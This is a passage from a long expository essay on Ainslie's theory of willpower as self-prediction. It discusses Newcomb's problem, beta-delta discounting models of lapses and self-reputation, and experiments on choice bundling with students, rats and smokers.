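Newcomb's problem is a standard philosophical puzzle about choices that are evidence of something they do not cause. A person can take one or both of two boxes. The open box contains $1,000, and the closed box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. A being who is very good at predicting such choices has already decided what to put in the closed box, and he put in the million only if he predicted that the person would take that box alone.

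The argument for taking both boxes is that the money is already in place, and whatever the closed box contains, the two together hold $1,000 more. The argument for taking one is that people who take only the closed box usually find the million. If the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, they can expect $900,000 on average, compared with $101,000 for people who take both. By this calculation, taking one box is better whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

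The drinker's calculation has the same form. It compares a small sure gain with a larger prize multiplied by a difference in probability, regardless of what causes the difference. Suppose that each man is born with a fixed constitution that determines how often he will drink, and that tonight's choice only reveals which constitution he has. Men who abstain tonight might then be 60 percentage points more likely to abstain on later nights, well above the 40 that the drinker needs. But abstaining tonight would not make this man any more likely to abstain later, so if he cares only about what his choice causes, he should have the drink.

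Ainslie argues that self-control differs from the original puzzle on this point. The closed box corresponds to all the benefits a person expects from resisting his greatest temptation over time, and the $1,000 is the pleasure of giving in once. The predictor is the person himself. His choice on Monday is evidence of what he is like, and on Tuesday he will remember it. If he abstained, he still has reason to believe that another sober night will lead to more, and this belief helps him abstain again. His choice affects later ones because he treats it as evidence about them.

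Ainslie uses this to explain why many people lean toward taking only one box. The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky gave the problem to students in 1992, found the same leaning, and attributed it to magical thinking, as if choosing one box could put the money there. Ainslie thinks the students applied a habit that works well in ordinary life to a one-off case where it doesn't fit. His explanation is plausible, but the students' answers don't rule out Shafir and Tversky's.

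Ainslie extends the argument to Calvinists, who believed that God had already decided whom to save but still did good works as a sign that they were among the chosen. He suggests that doing good to obtain this sign need not invalidate it, since the ability to do good for any reason may be what distinguishes the saved. Even if he is right, the works are only evidence of salvation and don't cause it. The drinker's sobriety is different because it consists of his own later choices.

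One way to test Ainslie's claim is to take away the drinker's memory. Suppose he knows that a drug will erase his memory of tonight by morning, and that the whiskey will leave no other trace. Drinking would still be evidence of what kind of man he is, but it could not lower his expectations tomorrow. If he then felt free to drink, the effect on his later selves must have been holding him back. If he still felt that he would be letting himself down, something else must matter to him too, perhaps what the choice shows about him at that moment. Ainslie's theory predicts that he would feel mostly free to drink.

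This argument is in some tension with the smoker's case. Ainslie writes that people know by now whether they are one-boxers or two-boxers about their greatest temptation. But a drinker who was certain he would stay sober would be in the same position as the smoker after the angel tells her she will never smoke again, and one drink would seem harmless. His self-knowledge can restrain him only if it is good enough to make tonight's choice informative and uncertain enough for that choice to change it.

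### Other explanations of resolve

Several philosophers explain resolve without treating choices as precedents. For Richard Holton, and for Bratman in his earlier work, a strong-willed person is one who doesn't reopen questions he has settled. The pianist decided in the morning to refuse the wine, and at dinner he doesn't reconsider. This fits the common experience that people who start arguing with themselves about a drink often end up having it. The pianist also doesn't need to predict what he will do next week.

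Bratman later gave more weight to the regret that a person can foresee. The pianist can expect to be glad after the performance that he refused, whereas the toxin drinker can expect only to be ill and to know that he would have kept the money anyway. Bratman therefore thinks that the pianist has good reason to stick to his plan and the toxin drinker does not, which matches most people's first reaction to the two cases.

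In Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice, a resolute person follows a plan because it was the best one to adopt, even if another option looks better when the time comes. By his own standards he does better than someone who keeps abandoning plans, and he does so without having to lock up the bottle. Later versions, such as Martin Peterson and Peter Vallentyne's, allow him to reconsider if he learns something he hadn't foreseen. The toxin drinker learns nothing unforeseen, since he knew all along that he would get the money before he had to drink. On this view he should drink, and because he knows that he will, he can form the intention and become rich.

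Ainslie objects that these theories describe what a steadfast person does without explaining what keeps him steadfast once his preference has changed. At dinner the pianist wants the wine, so he has a motive to reopen the question. He may be able to avoid thinking about it for a few minutes, but the wish to reconsider can return all evening. Ainslie relies instead on an expectation, which the pianist can't drop merely because it is inconvenient. He can still look for a reason why tonight is different, so this explanation doesn't fully remove the difficulty. In practice, expectation and refusing to reconsider may work together, because the fear of setting a precedent gives him a motive to keep his mind off the wine.

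Howard Rachlin's view that a pattern of sober days has a value of its own applies better to the pianist than to the toxin drinker. A good season of concerts is a pattern that one poor night would spoil, but drinking the toxin is a single event. It would belong to a pattern only if the man already valued always doing what he had resolved to do.

The philosopher Natalie Gold also starts from the conflict between successive selves but changes the question each self asks. Tonight's self can ask "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do now?", thinking of himself as one member of a team that includes his later selves. The team does best if every member abstains, so he abstains too. Economists call this team reasoning. It doesn't require him to believe that drinking tonight would make his later selves drink, so it avoids Bratman's worry about prediction.

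The angel's promise that the smoker will never smoke again lets us compare team reasoning with Ainslie's theory. In the drinker's version, he is promised that he will abstain on every later night. A clear day is still worth 8 when it comes and a drink only 5, so a team that gave no special weight to the present would want him to abstain tonight too. Ainslie's theory predicts that he will feel free to drink. The audiences' answer about the smoker favours Ainslie's theory, but only slightly, because they may have thought that one last cigarette does too little harm to matter.

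### The 2021 commentaries

In 2021 the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published 26 commentaries on a newer version of Ainslie's theory, in which he divides willpower into two methods. Suppression means keeping one's attention off a temptation or stifling the urge, and it always takes effort. Resolve means treating the choice as a test case, and Ainslie thinks it can become effortless when a person is sure of keeping his rule. For example, flight attendants who smoke may feel no urge to smoke during a flight.

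In *Resolve is always effortful*, Massin and Gauchot (2021) accept the division but deny that resolve is ever effortless. Seeing a cigarette as an instance of a general rule requires abstract thought, which has some mental cost, and Ainslie himself defines effort as the cost of using a method of self-control. If the flight attendants feel no urge, they have nothing to resist, so they aren't using willpower. Massin and Gauchot would call their abstinence a habit that earlier resolve produced.

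This disagreement is partly about words, since Ainslie also says that a bargain nobody contests any longer feels like a habit. But he distinguishes habits that are mere routine from those that still depend on a bargain, and the two should differ after a lapse. Someone who takes a new route to work one morning can easily go back to the old one the next day. But someone who has run every morning for years may find it harder to start again after staying in bed once without an excuse. Massin and Gauchot reply that a habit can depend on resolve to protect it without being a form of resolve.

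Other commentators objected that recursive self-prediction was underspecified. They found it unclear how people monitor their own resolve and picture their later choices, and they asked for mental mechanisms that experiments could test. Ainslie's answer to such demands is that the process is unusually hard to study from outside, because an experimenter can change the rewards on offer but can't directly set what a person expects of himself. He points to more familiar processes that grow stronger when a person notices their signs, such as panic, nausea and lying awake. He also proposes looking for resolve in the brain, where a person who relies on it should show less activity in the regions that suppress urges than one who resists the same temptation by suppression alone.

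These replies explain why evidence is scarce, but not how far one lapse should lower a person's expectations or which later choices it should affect. The economists Yves Le Yaouanq and Peter Schwardmann tried to observe self-prediction directly by having 200 adults do long, boring tasks twice, a week apart. Beforehand, the subjects said how much they intended to do, how much they thought they really would do, and how far they expected to revise these figures after the first session. They showed little awareness that they could learn anything about the second week from their behaviour in the first. Ainslie replies that nobody had asked them to control themselves, so they probably didn't regard their stated intentions as resolutions they could break.

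## A formal model in which a lapse reveals a weak will

Economists have worked out two reasons why one drink might lead to more. The drinker and his later selves may follow a strategy in which any lapse ends the rule, or he may be unsure how strong his will is and learn about it from what he does. The second explanation is less vulnerable to the objection that he could simply start again tomorrow.

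### A rule that one lapse ends for good

Both ideas are usually put in terms of quasi-hyperbolic discounting, also called beta-delta discounting. The economist David Laibson introduced it to the study of temptation in the 1990s, borrowing the formula from a 1968 model of how much one generation leaves to the next. A reward of size A is worth A if it comes at once. If it comes after D periods, it is worth

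V = βδ^D A

Here β, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the value of every delayed reward once, however long the delay, and δ is the fraction of value that survives each period of delay. With β = 0.5 and δ = 0.95 per day, a reward of 8 is worth 3.8 if it comes tomorrow and 3.61 if it comes the day after. Its value falls by more than half with the first day of delay and by 5 per cent of what remains with each later day.

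Suppose a person can have a drink every evening, indefinitely, and each drink brings an immediate pleasure b and a cost c the next day. Let b = 5, c = 8, β = 0.5 and δ = 0.95. Drinking tonight is then worth b − βδc = 5 − 3.8 = 1.2 to him. But he does not want to drink tomorrow, because seen from tonight, tomorrow's drink is worth βδ(b − δc) = 0.475 × (5 − 7.6) ≈ −1.24.

If one lapse ends abstinence for good, the rule holds when

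b − βδc ≤ [βδ/(1 − δ)](δc − b)

The left side is what he gains by drinking tonight. The right side is what he loses, as he sees it tonight, by drinking on every later evening. Dividing by 1 − δ sums the infinite series of later losses. The gain is 1.2 and the loss is 24.7, so he abstains.

The rule seems to hold too easily. With b still at 5, it would hold for any drink whose harm exceeds 5.53, while he would want to refuse a drink in advance only if its harm exceeded 5.26. This threat could therefore rule out almost any drink he would like to rule out, and broken resolutions ought to be rare. The same rewards also support many other patterns, such as drinking only on Saturdays, and nothing in the game favours one over another.

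The threat also works only if the series of evenings is endless. Brown (2008), in the Caltech doctoral thesis *Investigating Psychology-Influenced Economic Models in Lab, Field, and Theory*, points out that it fails if the drinker can reason backwards from a known last evening. On that evening he has nothing left to protect, so he drinks. The evening before, he knows he will drink on the last one whatever he does, so he drinks then too, and so on back to tonight.

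Even if there is no last evening, he could resume the rule after a lapse. Doing so the next evening is worth 23.5 more to him than drinking for ever (24.7 less the 1.2 he gives up that night), so he has good reason to excuse the lapse. But if he can foresee this when the first drink is in front of him, the threat of endless drinking no longer deters him.

### What the drinker does not know about himself

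In *Willpower and Personal Rules* (2004), the economists Bénabou and Tirole set the endless game aside for these reasons. They agree with Ainslie that people treat lapses as precedents, but think he doesn't clearly explain why one lapse should make another more likely. They propose that a person has a reputation with himself, which a lapse can damage.

Their model covers two days, which might be a Saturday and a Sunday. Each morning the drinker decides whether to try to stay sober. If he doesn't try, he drinks from the start. If he tries, a craving comes in the afternoon, and he either holds out or gives in. The table gives each outcome a letter and an illustrative value. (The letters and numbers are not Bénabou and Tirole's own.)

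| What he does that day | Value | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Does not try | N | 20 |
| Tries, then gives in | G | 22 |
| Tries and holds out | F − R | 35 − 7 = 28 |

F is the benefit of a sober day, including its later effects on his health, and R is the discomfort of resisting the craving. Even a failed attempt is better than none, because he drinks less.

Temptation distorts both decisions. In the morning, the prospect of drinking at once makes the 20 feel like 25. In the afternoon, the craving feels worse than it is, by an amount that depends on the strength of his will, which is β in the discounting formula. If his will is strong, β is 0.8 and the discomfort of 7 feels like 7/0.8, or 8.75. If it is weak, β is 0.5 and the discomfort feels like 14. Holding out brings 13 more than giving in (35 − 22), so a strong-willed man holds out, but a weak-willed man who thinks only of that day gives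 in.

The drinker doesn't know in advance which of these men he is. Let ρ be the probability he assigns to having a strong will. On Sunday morning, trying is worth 28ρ + 22(1 − ρ) to him. He tries only if this is at least 25, which requires ρ to be at least 0.5.

On Saturday afternoon the craving reveals his true strength of will. If it is weak, giving in would spare him 1 unit (14 − 13). But strong-willed men never give in in this version of the model, so if he remembers the lapse on Sunday he will know that he is weak. He will then see no point in trying and will get 20, when a failed attempt would have got him 22. On Saturday he cares about this loss, and it gives him a reason to hold out. He does so if

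R/β_w − (F − G) ≤ δλ[V(ρ⁺) − V(ρ⁻)]

In this condition, β_w is the value of β for a weak will, δ is the discount factor from one day to the next, and λ is the chance that on Sunday he will remember a lapse. His Sunday estimate of ρ is ρ⁺ if he remembers no lapse and ρ⁻ if he remembers one. V is the value of Sunday to a weak-willed man who begins it with that estimate, as he would judge it without the morning's temptation. The left side is the relief he gets from giving in, and the right side is the damage to his reputation with himself. If he would otherwise try on Sunday and δ is 0.95, the left side is 1 and the right side is 1.9λ, so he holds out if his chance of remembering a lapse is above about 53 per cent.

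In this model, the drinker can't start afresh just by deciding to. On Sunday morning he can forgive himself and resolve to do better, but he still knows what Saturday's lapse revealed about his will. He expects to give in by the afternoon, which makes trying worth 22 against a temptation that feels like 25. The obstacle is his own belief, not a threat that someone could call off. To escape it, he would have to forget the lapse or explain it in a way that left his opinion of himself intact.

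The answer depends on the assumption that he still has something to learn about his will. A man who has stopped and restarted drinking for twenty years already knows a good deal about it, so one more lapse should not change his estimate much. The model also makes a lapse unusually informative, because a single remembered one proves that his will is weak.

### Why he remembers the drink better than the craving

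If the drinker could recall on Sunday how strong his will had been on Saturday, he would learn nothing more about it from what he had done. A weak-willed man who held out would still know he was weak, so he would gain no reputation with himself. Bénabou and Tirole therefore have to assume that people remember what they did better than what they felt.

Some evidence supports this. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues found that patients' later judgements of painful medical procedures differed systematically from what they reported during them. Other studies found similar errors when people recalled hunger, exhaustion and craving. People also have a motive to misremember, since it is more comfortable to think that they were strong. It is harder to deny physical evidence of what one did, such as an empty bottle, than to revise the memory of a feeling in one's favour.

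It is less certain that people manage their behaviour to protect this kind of self-knowledge. The psychologists George Quattrone and Amos Tversky found that people sometimes do something similar. Their subjects kept a hand in very cold water for longer when they believed that tolerating it was a sign of a healthy heart, and for less time when they believed it was a sign of an unhealthy one. But this belief concerned their hearts, not their willpower, and the experimenters had suggested it. Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann's subjects hardly expected to learn anything about themselves from their first week of boring work, which is a difficulty for a model in which people foresee such learning. And in 2004 Bénabou and Tirole knew of no experiment that directly tested whether people keep rules out of concern for self-reputation.

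### Confidence and forced abstinence

A drinker who starts with ρ at 0.7 has a reputation worth keeping. If he is sure to remember any lapse, he holds out on Saturday even if his will is weak, and tries again on Sunday. A drinker who starts at 0.3 has less reason to hold out. If every weak-willed man at 0.3 did so, a sober Saturday would not be evidence of a strong will, so his estimate would stay at 0.3 and he would not try on Sunday. Holding out helps him only if weak-willed men often fail to do it. In the model's equilibrium, each day's choice is the best reply to how the other day's self will act and reason. There, a weak-willed man who starts at 0.3 holds out 43 per cent of the time, which is just low enough for a sober Saturday to raise ρ to 0.5.

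If someone else keeps him sober on Saturday, he loses this chance to learn. His estimate on Sunday is still 0.3, and he does not try. If he had been free and stayed sober on Saturday, he would have tried on Sunday with a probability of about 0.53. Bénabou and Tirole apply this to children of strict parents, who may reach adulthood without finding out what they can resist. They also use it to explain how people can relapse after long enforced abstinence. For someone with very little confidence, though, the better behaviour during the period of control is worth more than the lost lesson.

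### Excuses, and rules that become too strict

Bénabou and Tirole add to the model days when holding out is so hard that a strong-willed person would sensibly give in. When the drinker looks back at a lapse, he must then decide whether to blame his will or the circumstances. With this addition, they find four patterns of behaviour that can be self-sustaining.

| Rule | Strong will, ordinary day | Strong will, hard day | Weak will, ordinary day | Weak will, hard day |
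|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impulsive | Holds out | Gives in | Gives in | Gives in |
| Flexible | Holds out | Gives in | Holds out | Gives in |
| Bright line | Holds out | Holds out | Holds out | Gives in |
| Compulsive | Holds out | Holds out | Gives in | Gives in |

The flexible rule is often the best, but it depends on the drinker remembering accurately which days were hard. If he can always tell later that a day was hard, giving in that day is no evidence of a weak will, because a strong-willed man would have done the same, and the lapse does no harm beyond the drink itself. If he can never tell, he can claim a hard day whenever he likes, and the rule fails.

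A doubtful excuse protects the drinker more if he was confident before the lapse. Suppose that a quarter of days are hard, and that strong-willed men give in only on those days while weak-willed men always give in. Since even a strong-willed man now fails sometimes, the drinker needs ρ to be at least 0.67 before he will try. If he starts at 0.9 and lapses on a day when he can't tell whether it was a hard one, his estimate falls to 0.69 and he still tries the next day. If he starts at 0.8, it falls to 0.5 and he gives up. In the earlier example, the drinker's rule collapsed after his lapse at the wedding, but a man who trusted himself more might have recovered from the same lapse.

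But a man who forgives himself easily also has less to fear from a drink he has no special excuse for. Bénabou and Tirole find that unreliable excuses weaken the self-control of weak-willed people, especially those who are confident. Strong-willed people may instead become stricter, because they no longer trust even their good excuses.

This strictness can harm them. Suppose resisting on a hard day costs 15 and brings benefits worth only 13 more than giving in, so that even by the drinker's own cool judgement holding out is a mistake. If his will is strong, the cost feels like 18.75, which makes giving in more attractive by 5.75. But if giving in would stop him trying tomorrow, he would lose about 6.2, so he holds out. He gives up something worth having to avoid looking weak to himself. Bénabou and Tirole explain misers, workaholics and people with anorexia in this way, and Ainslie has also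 written about rules that become compulsive. Such people fear that they care too much about the present, and this fear makes them seem to care too much about the future. Some would be better off if they could forget their lapses.

A two-day model is weak support for such a large claim, and anorexia in particular has other causes. There is a convincing case for the more modest claim that a person who doubts his will has more reason to refuse sensible exceptions than one who trusts it.

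A diary can support a rule by making lapses harder to forget. Someone who has just given in may have little reason to write it down, but in the model he doesn't have to. If people who held out make an entry, and inventing one is more trouble than it is worth, a blank page is itself evidence of a lapse. A resolution to think over the day each evening can work the same way, since the drinker will notice that he has been avoiding the subject.

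With the same incentives, the version with excuses can have as many as three equilibria. In one, the drinker takes every lapse as proof of a weak will, so a strong-willed drinker does not risk one. In another, he excuses lapses on hard days, so a strong-willed drinker can lapse then. Both interpretations are self-fulfilling, so Bratman's question of why it is rational to hold one expectation rather than the other arises again, at least for lapses that have an excuse.

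### Whether beta-delta curves can explain willpower

Ainslie objects that most of the economists' models either have people remove the temptation beforehand or give them a separate supply of willpower to fight it with. He wants an account of someone who faces the temptation, weighs it against everything else they expect, and still refuses.

Ainslie also objects, as he did about bundling, that a δ such as 0.95 per day assumes patience that people have to learn. Even adults, he adds, discount steeply when they want relief from boredom or an unpleasant noise. People can't simply decide to discount less. If they could, a child would make a birthday two months away feel only one month away. She needs a motive to become patient, and Ainslie finds it in the high tail of the hyperbolic discount curve.

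Bénabou and Tirole's model answers the complaint about willpower. Their drinker needs no special reserve of strength, because what he expects to follow is enough to make him hold out during the craving, even with the drink available. Ainslie allows in a footnote that a beta-delta discounter whose curves were already shallow might treat a choice as a test case, and he names Bénabou and Tirole as an exception among the economists. Their model also lacks the single prediction that he thinks economists want, since it can have as many as three equilibria.

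The objection about δ still holds. In the endless game with b = 5, c = 8 and β = 0.5, the rule fails once δ drops below 0.77, meaning that each further day takes away more than 23 per cent of a reward's value. Bénabou and Tirole's two-day model has the same problem, though it is less obvious because F already includes the later health benefits, valued as of that evening. If the drinker discounted those benefits steeply, F would be smaller and he would have less reason to hold out. So the models refute the claim that precedents work only for hyperbolic discounters, but they assume the patience that Ainslie wants to explain.

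### If giving in strengthens the next temptation

In Brown's thesis, a lapse matters because it makes the next occasion more tempting. His example is a choice at breakfast between a doughnut and a grapefruit. The grapefruit is better overall, but the doughnut's pleasure is immediate, so the eater values it at its ordinary worth divided by β. β falls each time he eats the doughnut, which makes the next one more tempting, and rises each time he refuses.

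Suppose the doughnut is worth 6 and the grapefruit 10, so that on a single morning he eats the doughnut if β is below 0.6. Let refusing raise β by 0.1 and giving in lower it by 0.05. A man with β at 0.52 would eat the doughnut if he had only one breakfast ahead. With three ahead, he refuses, because refusing raises his β to 0.62, where he will keep refusing, while giving in lowers it to 0.47, from which he won't recover in time. Brown calls this the precedent effect, and it occurs even though he knows which breakfast is the last.

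A man with β at 0.58 has the stronger will, yet he eats the first doughnut. He would drop only to 0.53, where he would still refuse on both remaining mornings, so he can indulge once without lapsing again. Brown calls this the procrastination effect and compares it to Mardi Gras and bachelor parties. His model therefore allows harmless lapses, which tempt people who can rely on themselves to abstain later. One lapse ends abstinence for good only if the person is always so close to the threshold that a single step down puts him below it, which Brown admits requires strict assumptions.

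Brown adds that a false belief could help. If the stronger man believed that one doughnut would lead to doughnuts for ever, he would refuse the first and never discover his mistake. Brown compares this to people who have never taken cocaine or heroin because they believe a single dose makes addiction unavoidable.

Brown bases his main assumption on the disputed comparison of the will to a muscle. But he needs to assume only that giving in makes the next temptation stronger, which could equally result from habit or a response to cues. A lapse would then still do harm beyond the occasion itself, because starting afresh would be possible but harder than before. Having an excuse wouldn't help, because a drink at a wedding would strengthen the temptation as much as any other drink.

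The imaginary drug that wipes out the drinker's memory of tonight would distinguish the two models. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, a lapse that he can't remember or discover does no harm to his later self-control, while in Brown's it does as much harm as any other lapse. Brown proposes a more practical test, in which people record how hard each task was. These records would reveal a weak will even in someone who held out, so self-reputation would give a weak-willed person no reason to hold out. In Brown's model, the records would make no difference. Both processes could well operate in a real drinker.

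### If people do not look far enough ahead

In *It will be worth it, in the end* (2026), the psychologist Philip Newall and the economist Mike Peacey propose that people discount exponentially, but only as far ahead as they have imagined. Their model doesn't use hyperbolic or beta-delta curves. In the model, people imagine the consequences of a choice starting from the present and stop at some horizon, because imagining takes attention. They give no weight to anything beyond that horizon. A drinker who imagines tonight only up to midnight counts the pleasure of drinking but not the hangover the next morning.

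To explain why he planned to stay sober, Newall and Peacey add that imagining a stretch of time in detail takes more attention when it is near than when it is far off. When he thinks about an evening next month, he can easily imagine the morning after it too. When the evening arrives, the same amount of attention may let him imagine only the next few hours. His preference reverses even though his discount rate has not changed.

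Newall and Peacey cite a study in which people continued a story about a man who wakes up and thinks about his future. Heroin addicts' stories extended nine days ahead on average, compared with 4.7 years for comparable people who were not addicted. This fits the theory, but addiction might also shorten people's horizons. They report no experiment of their own. They recommend thinking further ahead as an alternative to locking temptation away.

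Their two assumptions do not connect one evening's choice with the next. If a person with a long horizon prefers the clear day to the drink, he will abstain tonight for the sake of tomorrow alone, without needing a rule. If he makes one exception, he loses one clear day. Much of the argument about lapses is then unnecessary. He could still learn from a lapse that he tends not to look far enough ahead, but the remedy would be to picture the next morning more fully, which he could do as well after a lapse as before it.

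The account is less convincing as an explanation of people who see the consequences and give in anyway. Wang and Monterosso's relapsing smoker knows where he is going when he sets out to buy cigarettes. Newall and Peacey could reasonably reply that knowing about a bad morning is different from imagining it, but they would then need a way to measure how fully someone has imagined the future without relying on whether he gave in.

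## Choosing for many weeks at once: experiments with students, rats and smokers

The evening drinker's rule depends on his connecting tonight's choice with later ones. In imposed bundling, experimenters make that connection for people by having one decision settle several occasions. Ainslie's theory depends on spontaneous bundling, in which people make the connection unaided. Several experiments have found that imposed bundling makes subjects choose more patiently, but the evidence that people bundle spontaneously is much weaker.

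### One decision for several occasions

In 2001 the psychologists Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello offered students a choice between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later, every week for five weeks. The rewards were money in one version and pizza in another. Students who decided in the first week for all five weeks chose more patiently than students who decided afresh each week. Another group also decided week by week, but the experimenters suggested at the start that their present choice might predict their later ones. This group's patience fell between that of the other two.

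We would expect this order from the drinker's arithmetic. A binding decision makes later patience certain after a patient choice and impossible after an impatient one, so the gap between p and q is as wide as possible. A hint may widen the gap a little, but the student can still make an exception next week.

Those who chose for all five weeks may also have been more patient because their totals were five times as large, and people discount large sums less steeply than small ones (the magnitude effect). Stein and Madden (2021), in *Choice bundling, unpacked*, point out that earlier bundling experiments had the same weakness. It matters less in animal experiments because animals rarely show the magnitude effect.

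Ainslie and Monterosso (2003), in *Building blocks of self-control*, tested imposed bundles on eight rats. One lever delivered sugar solution at once, in amounts that varied between sessions from 25 to 150 microlitres. The other always delivered 150 microlitres after three seconds. In half of the 72 sessions, each press brought one delivery, and in the other half it brought the same delivery three times, six seconds apart, before the rat could choose again. When the immediate amount was 50, 75 or 100 microlitres, the rats chose the delayed sugar more often if each press brought three deliveries. At each of the other amounts, they nearly always chose the same lever whether a press brought one delivery or three. The difference was very clear in the first half of the experiment and weaker in the second, though still unlikely to be due to chance.

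Mazur's formula predicts such a shift. For a rat with k = 0.3 per second (an illustrative value), 150 microlitres in three seconds is worth as much as 79 microlitres now. When each choice brings three deliveries, each immediate delivery must be 93 microlitres to match the delayed ones. A rat that discounted exponentially would need the same immediate amount in both conditions.

The single presses also came about six seconds apart, so a rat that pressed the same lever three times in a row got nearly the same sugar, at nearly the same times, as a rat whose one press determined all three deliveries. If the rats had already valued their presses as a series, imposing a bundle should have made little difference. The experiment therefore supports Ainslie's account of why bundles make choices more patient, but also suggests that rats don't bundle on their own.

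Stein and Madden dealt with the magnitude effect in people by keeping the totals fixed. Their 252 subjects, American adults recruited online, chose between imaginary sums of $500 now and $1,000 later. The experimenters adjusted the delay until the two options seemed equally good. In other rounds, the same sums came in three or nine instalments. With a three-week delay and three instalments, for example, subjects chose between three payments of about $167 (now, in three weeks and in six weeks) and three of about $333 (in three, six and nine weeks).

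| Number of payments | Longest delay subjects accepted, on average | Delay predicted by Mazur's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 266 days | (starting point) |
| 3 | 443 days | 407 days |
| 9 | 715 days | 653 days |

The averages are calculated on a logarithmic scale and exclude 30 people who failed attention checks. The predictions are for someone who would wait 266 days for the single payment. An exponential discounter would accept the same delay in all three rounds, so the averages fit the hyperbola much better. But the formula predicted individuals' answers poorly. The standard deviation of its errors corresponds to a factor of seven to nine, so it could easily predict a wait of one year for someone who would accept seven years. The number of payments accounted for about 10 per cent of the variation in answers that other factors in the analysis left unexplained.

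These subjects gave up nothing by waiting, because the money was imaginary. They also spent a median of about six minutes on the whole survey, and at the longest delays the last of nine instalments would have come after 225 years. Stein and Madden recommend that later studies using this method use no more than three instalments.

Smokers also become more patient when choices are bundled for them, at least with hypothetical money. In *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains*, Stein and colleagues (2022) recruited 302 people who smoked at least ten cigarettes a day. Half chose between gains and half between losses. The researchers found the delay at which $900 seemed worth $450 to each person and used it as the interval between payments. They then adjusted the smaller, sooner sum until it seemed equal to the $900. For someone who fits Mazur's formula, that sum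 should be $450 for a single payment, $532 for each of three payments and $614 for each of nine.

Bundles of three and nine instalments raised the value of the delayed sums, but nine did not reliably raise it more than three. The average sum for a single payment was already above $540, so the two stages of the experiment gave inconsistent results. Stein and colleagues think their measure may have been too coarse to detect a difference between three and nine instalments. Bundle size accounted for only about 3.5 per cent of the otherwise unexplained variation, roughly a third of the figure in the earlier study. The two studies used different methods, so this doesn't show that smokers respond less to bundles than other people do.

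Bundling had a larger effect on choices about losses. It made smokers more willing to lose a smaller sum now to avoid losing a larger one later, which is the patient choice. Stein and colleagues therefore suggest that treatment might focus more on the repeated harms of continued smoking than on the benefits of stopping. This is worth trying, but they did not test choices about health or cigarettes. For 57 of the 302 smokers, the last payment would have come after the end of their expected lifespan, but excluding them did not change the main result.

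### A hint that today predicts next week

A hint resembles what Ainslie thinks people do for themselves more closely than a binding decision does, because it leaves every later choice open. *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, a systematic review from 2019, found four bundling experiments, of which three had positive results. Two of the four included a hint, and according to the review, discounting fell in both. But Stein and Madden note that the effect of Kirby and Guastello's hint was statistically significant for choices about food but not for choices about money.

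Hofmeyr, Ainslie and colleagues (2011), in *The relationship between addiction and reward bundling*, tested 30 regular smokers and 30 non-smokers, all undergraduates at the University of Cape Town. On four occasions two weeks apart, each student chose between a smaller, sooner sum and a larger, later one, and received the money they chose. One group made the choices separately. The experimenters suggested that a second group treat each decision as part of the series, and told a third that their first choice would apply to all four occasions. Smokers chose the larger sums more often when the series was suggested or imposed, and this preference grew with experience. Non-smokers showed neither effect.

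Hofmeyr and colleagues had expected non-smokers to respond less. They reasoned that people without addictions already tend to bundle such choices into a series, so a reminder would affect them less. But the non-smokers may instead have been patient enough to want the larger sums for reasons unrelated to precedent. The groups were also very small. If the experimenters divided the students evenly, each condition had ten smokers and ten non-smokers, too few to detect a modest effect.

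The smokers' result also has two possible explanations. The smokers may have started treating each choice as a precedent once somebody pointed out the connection, as Ainslie's theory predicts, or they may have guessed which choice the experimenters hoped for. Even if the first explanation is right, the more a hint changes people's choices, the less they could have been bundling without it. So the experiment is better evidence that smokers can bundle than that they normally do.

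Reminding people of later choices may even make them less patient. Consumer researchers have proposed that people choosing between a tasty breakfast and a healthy one are more likely to take the tasty one if they see it as the first of several breakfasts, because they can enjoy themselves today and plan to be sensible tomorrow. The drinker does the same when he tells himself "just this once". Kirby and Guastello discouraged such plans by hinting that today's choice might predict the later ones, which a plain reminder of future breakfasts does not do.

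Ainslie concedes that the results of bundling experiments with short series and fairly small rewards "have not been dramatic". The short series are a reasonable explanation, since four nights were too few for the drinker as well. But a rule against drinking may have to withstand strong cravings for years, which is much harder than choosing a slightly larger sum four or five times.

### Bundling real money without being told to

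In *Do People Bundle Sequences of Choices?*, Ainslie, Harrison and colleagues (2018) tried to isolate bundling by the standards of experimental economics. Subjects chose between a smaller sum of real money sooner and a larger sum later. The experimenters varied the conditions to distinguish bundling from the magnitude effect and from precommitment. Someone who settles a later choice in advance may choose patiently only because the temptation is still far away, as Rachlin and Green's pigeons did, without adding up a series of rewards.

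The experimenters also measured how willing their subjects were to take risks, because attitudes to risk help to show how fast the value of extra money falls. If a second $50 means much less to a man than the first, he may take $50 now rather than wait for $100. He will look impatient although he merely has little use for the extra money. The experimenters could then correct for this. Their statistical model allowed for exponential, hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic discounting in the same set of choices, without assuming that one curve fitted everybody.

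The experiment strongly supported the hypothesis that subjects bundled their choices when conditions allowed it, and that they discounted differently as a result. Of the experiments on money, it provides the best evidence that people will treat a series of choices as a whole when they can. It is less informative about why they do so. A change in discounting between conditions can show that people valued the series differently, but not that they took one choice as a sign of how they would make the next. Someone might consider the whole series because he likes planning ahead, without thinking about whether he is setting himself a bad example.

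Stein and Madden's experiment allows a rough check on whether bundling outlasts the conditions that encourage it. Half of their subjects began with nine payments, went on to three and ended with one, while the other half went in the opposite order. With three payments, people who had come down from nine accepted delays about 2.4 times as long as people who had come up from one. With a single payment, the two groups did not differ reliably, so having just chosen for nine and then three payments had no clear effect once each choice stood alone. This is at most weak evidence against spontaneous bundling, because people choosing an imaginary one-off payment have no personal rule to protect.

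### What people expect their own behaviour to tell them

A person who treats this week's choice as a precedent must expect it to help predict next week's. Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann (2019) measured that expectation in *Learning about One's Self*, for which they recruited 187 people in Munich to do a boring task, dragging sliders across a screen. Work is more useful than money for studying temptation because it can't be stored or borrowed. People who get money early can save it, and people who have to wait can often borrow, so their choices about payment dates may reveal little about temptation.

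The subjects worked online on two days about a week apart. On each day they could complete up to 40 screens, each taking about three and a half minutes, and could stop whenever they liked. The first five screens paid €5, the next five €4, and so on down to 10 cents for the last five. Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann counted 20 screens or more as high effort. A few days before each session, subjects said how many screens they would like to commit themselves to, and there was a 5 per cent chance that the experimenters would hold them to it. Those who were not held to it also estimated the probability that they would reach 20 screens. The analysis covers the 168 people who remained free to choose on both days.

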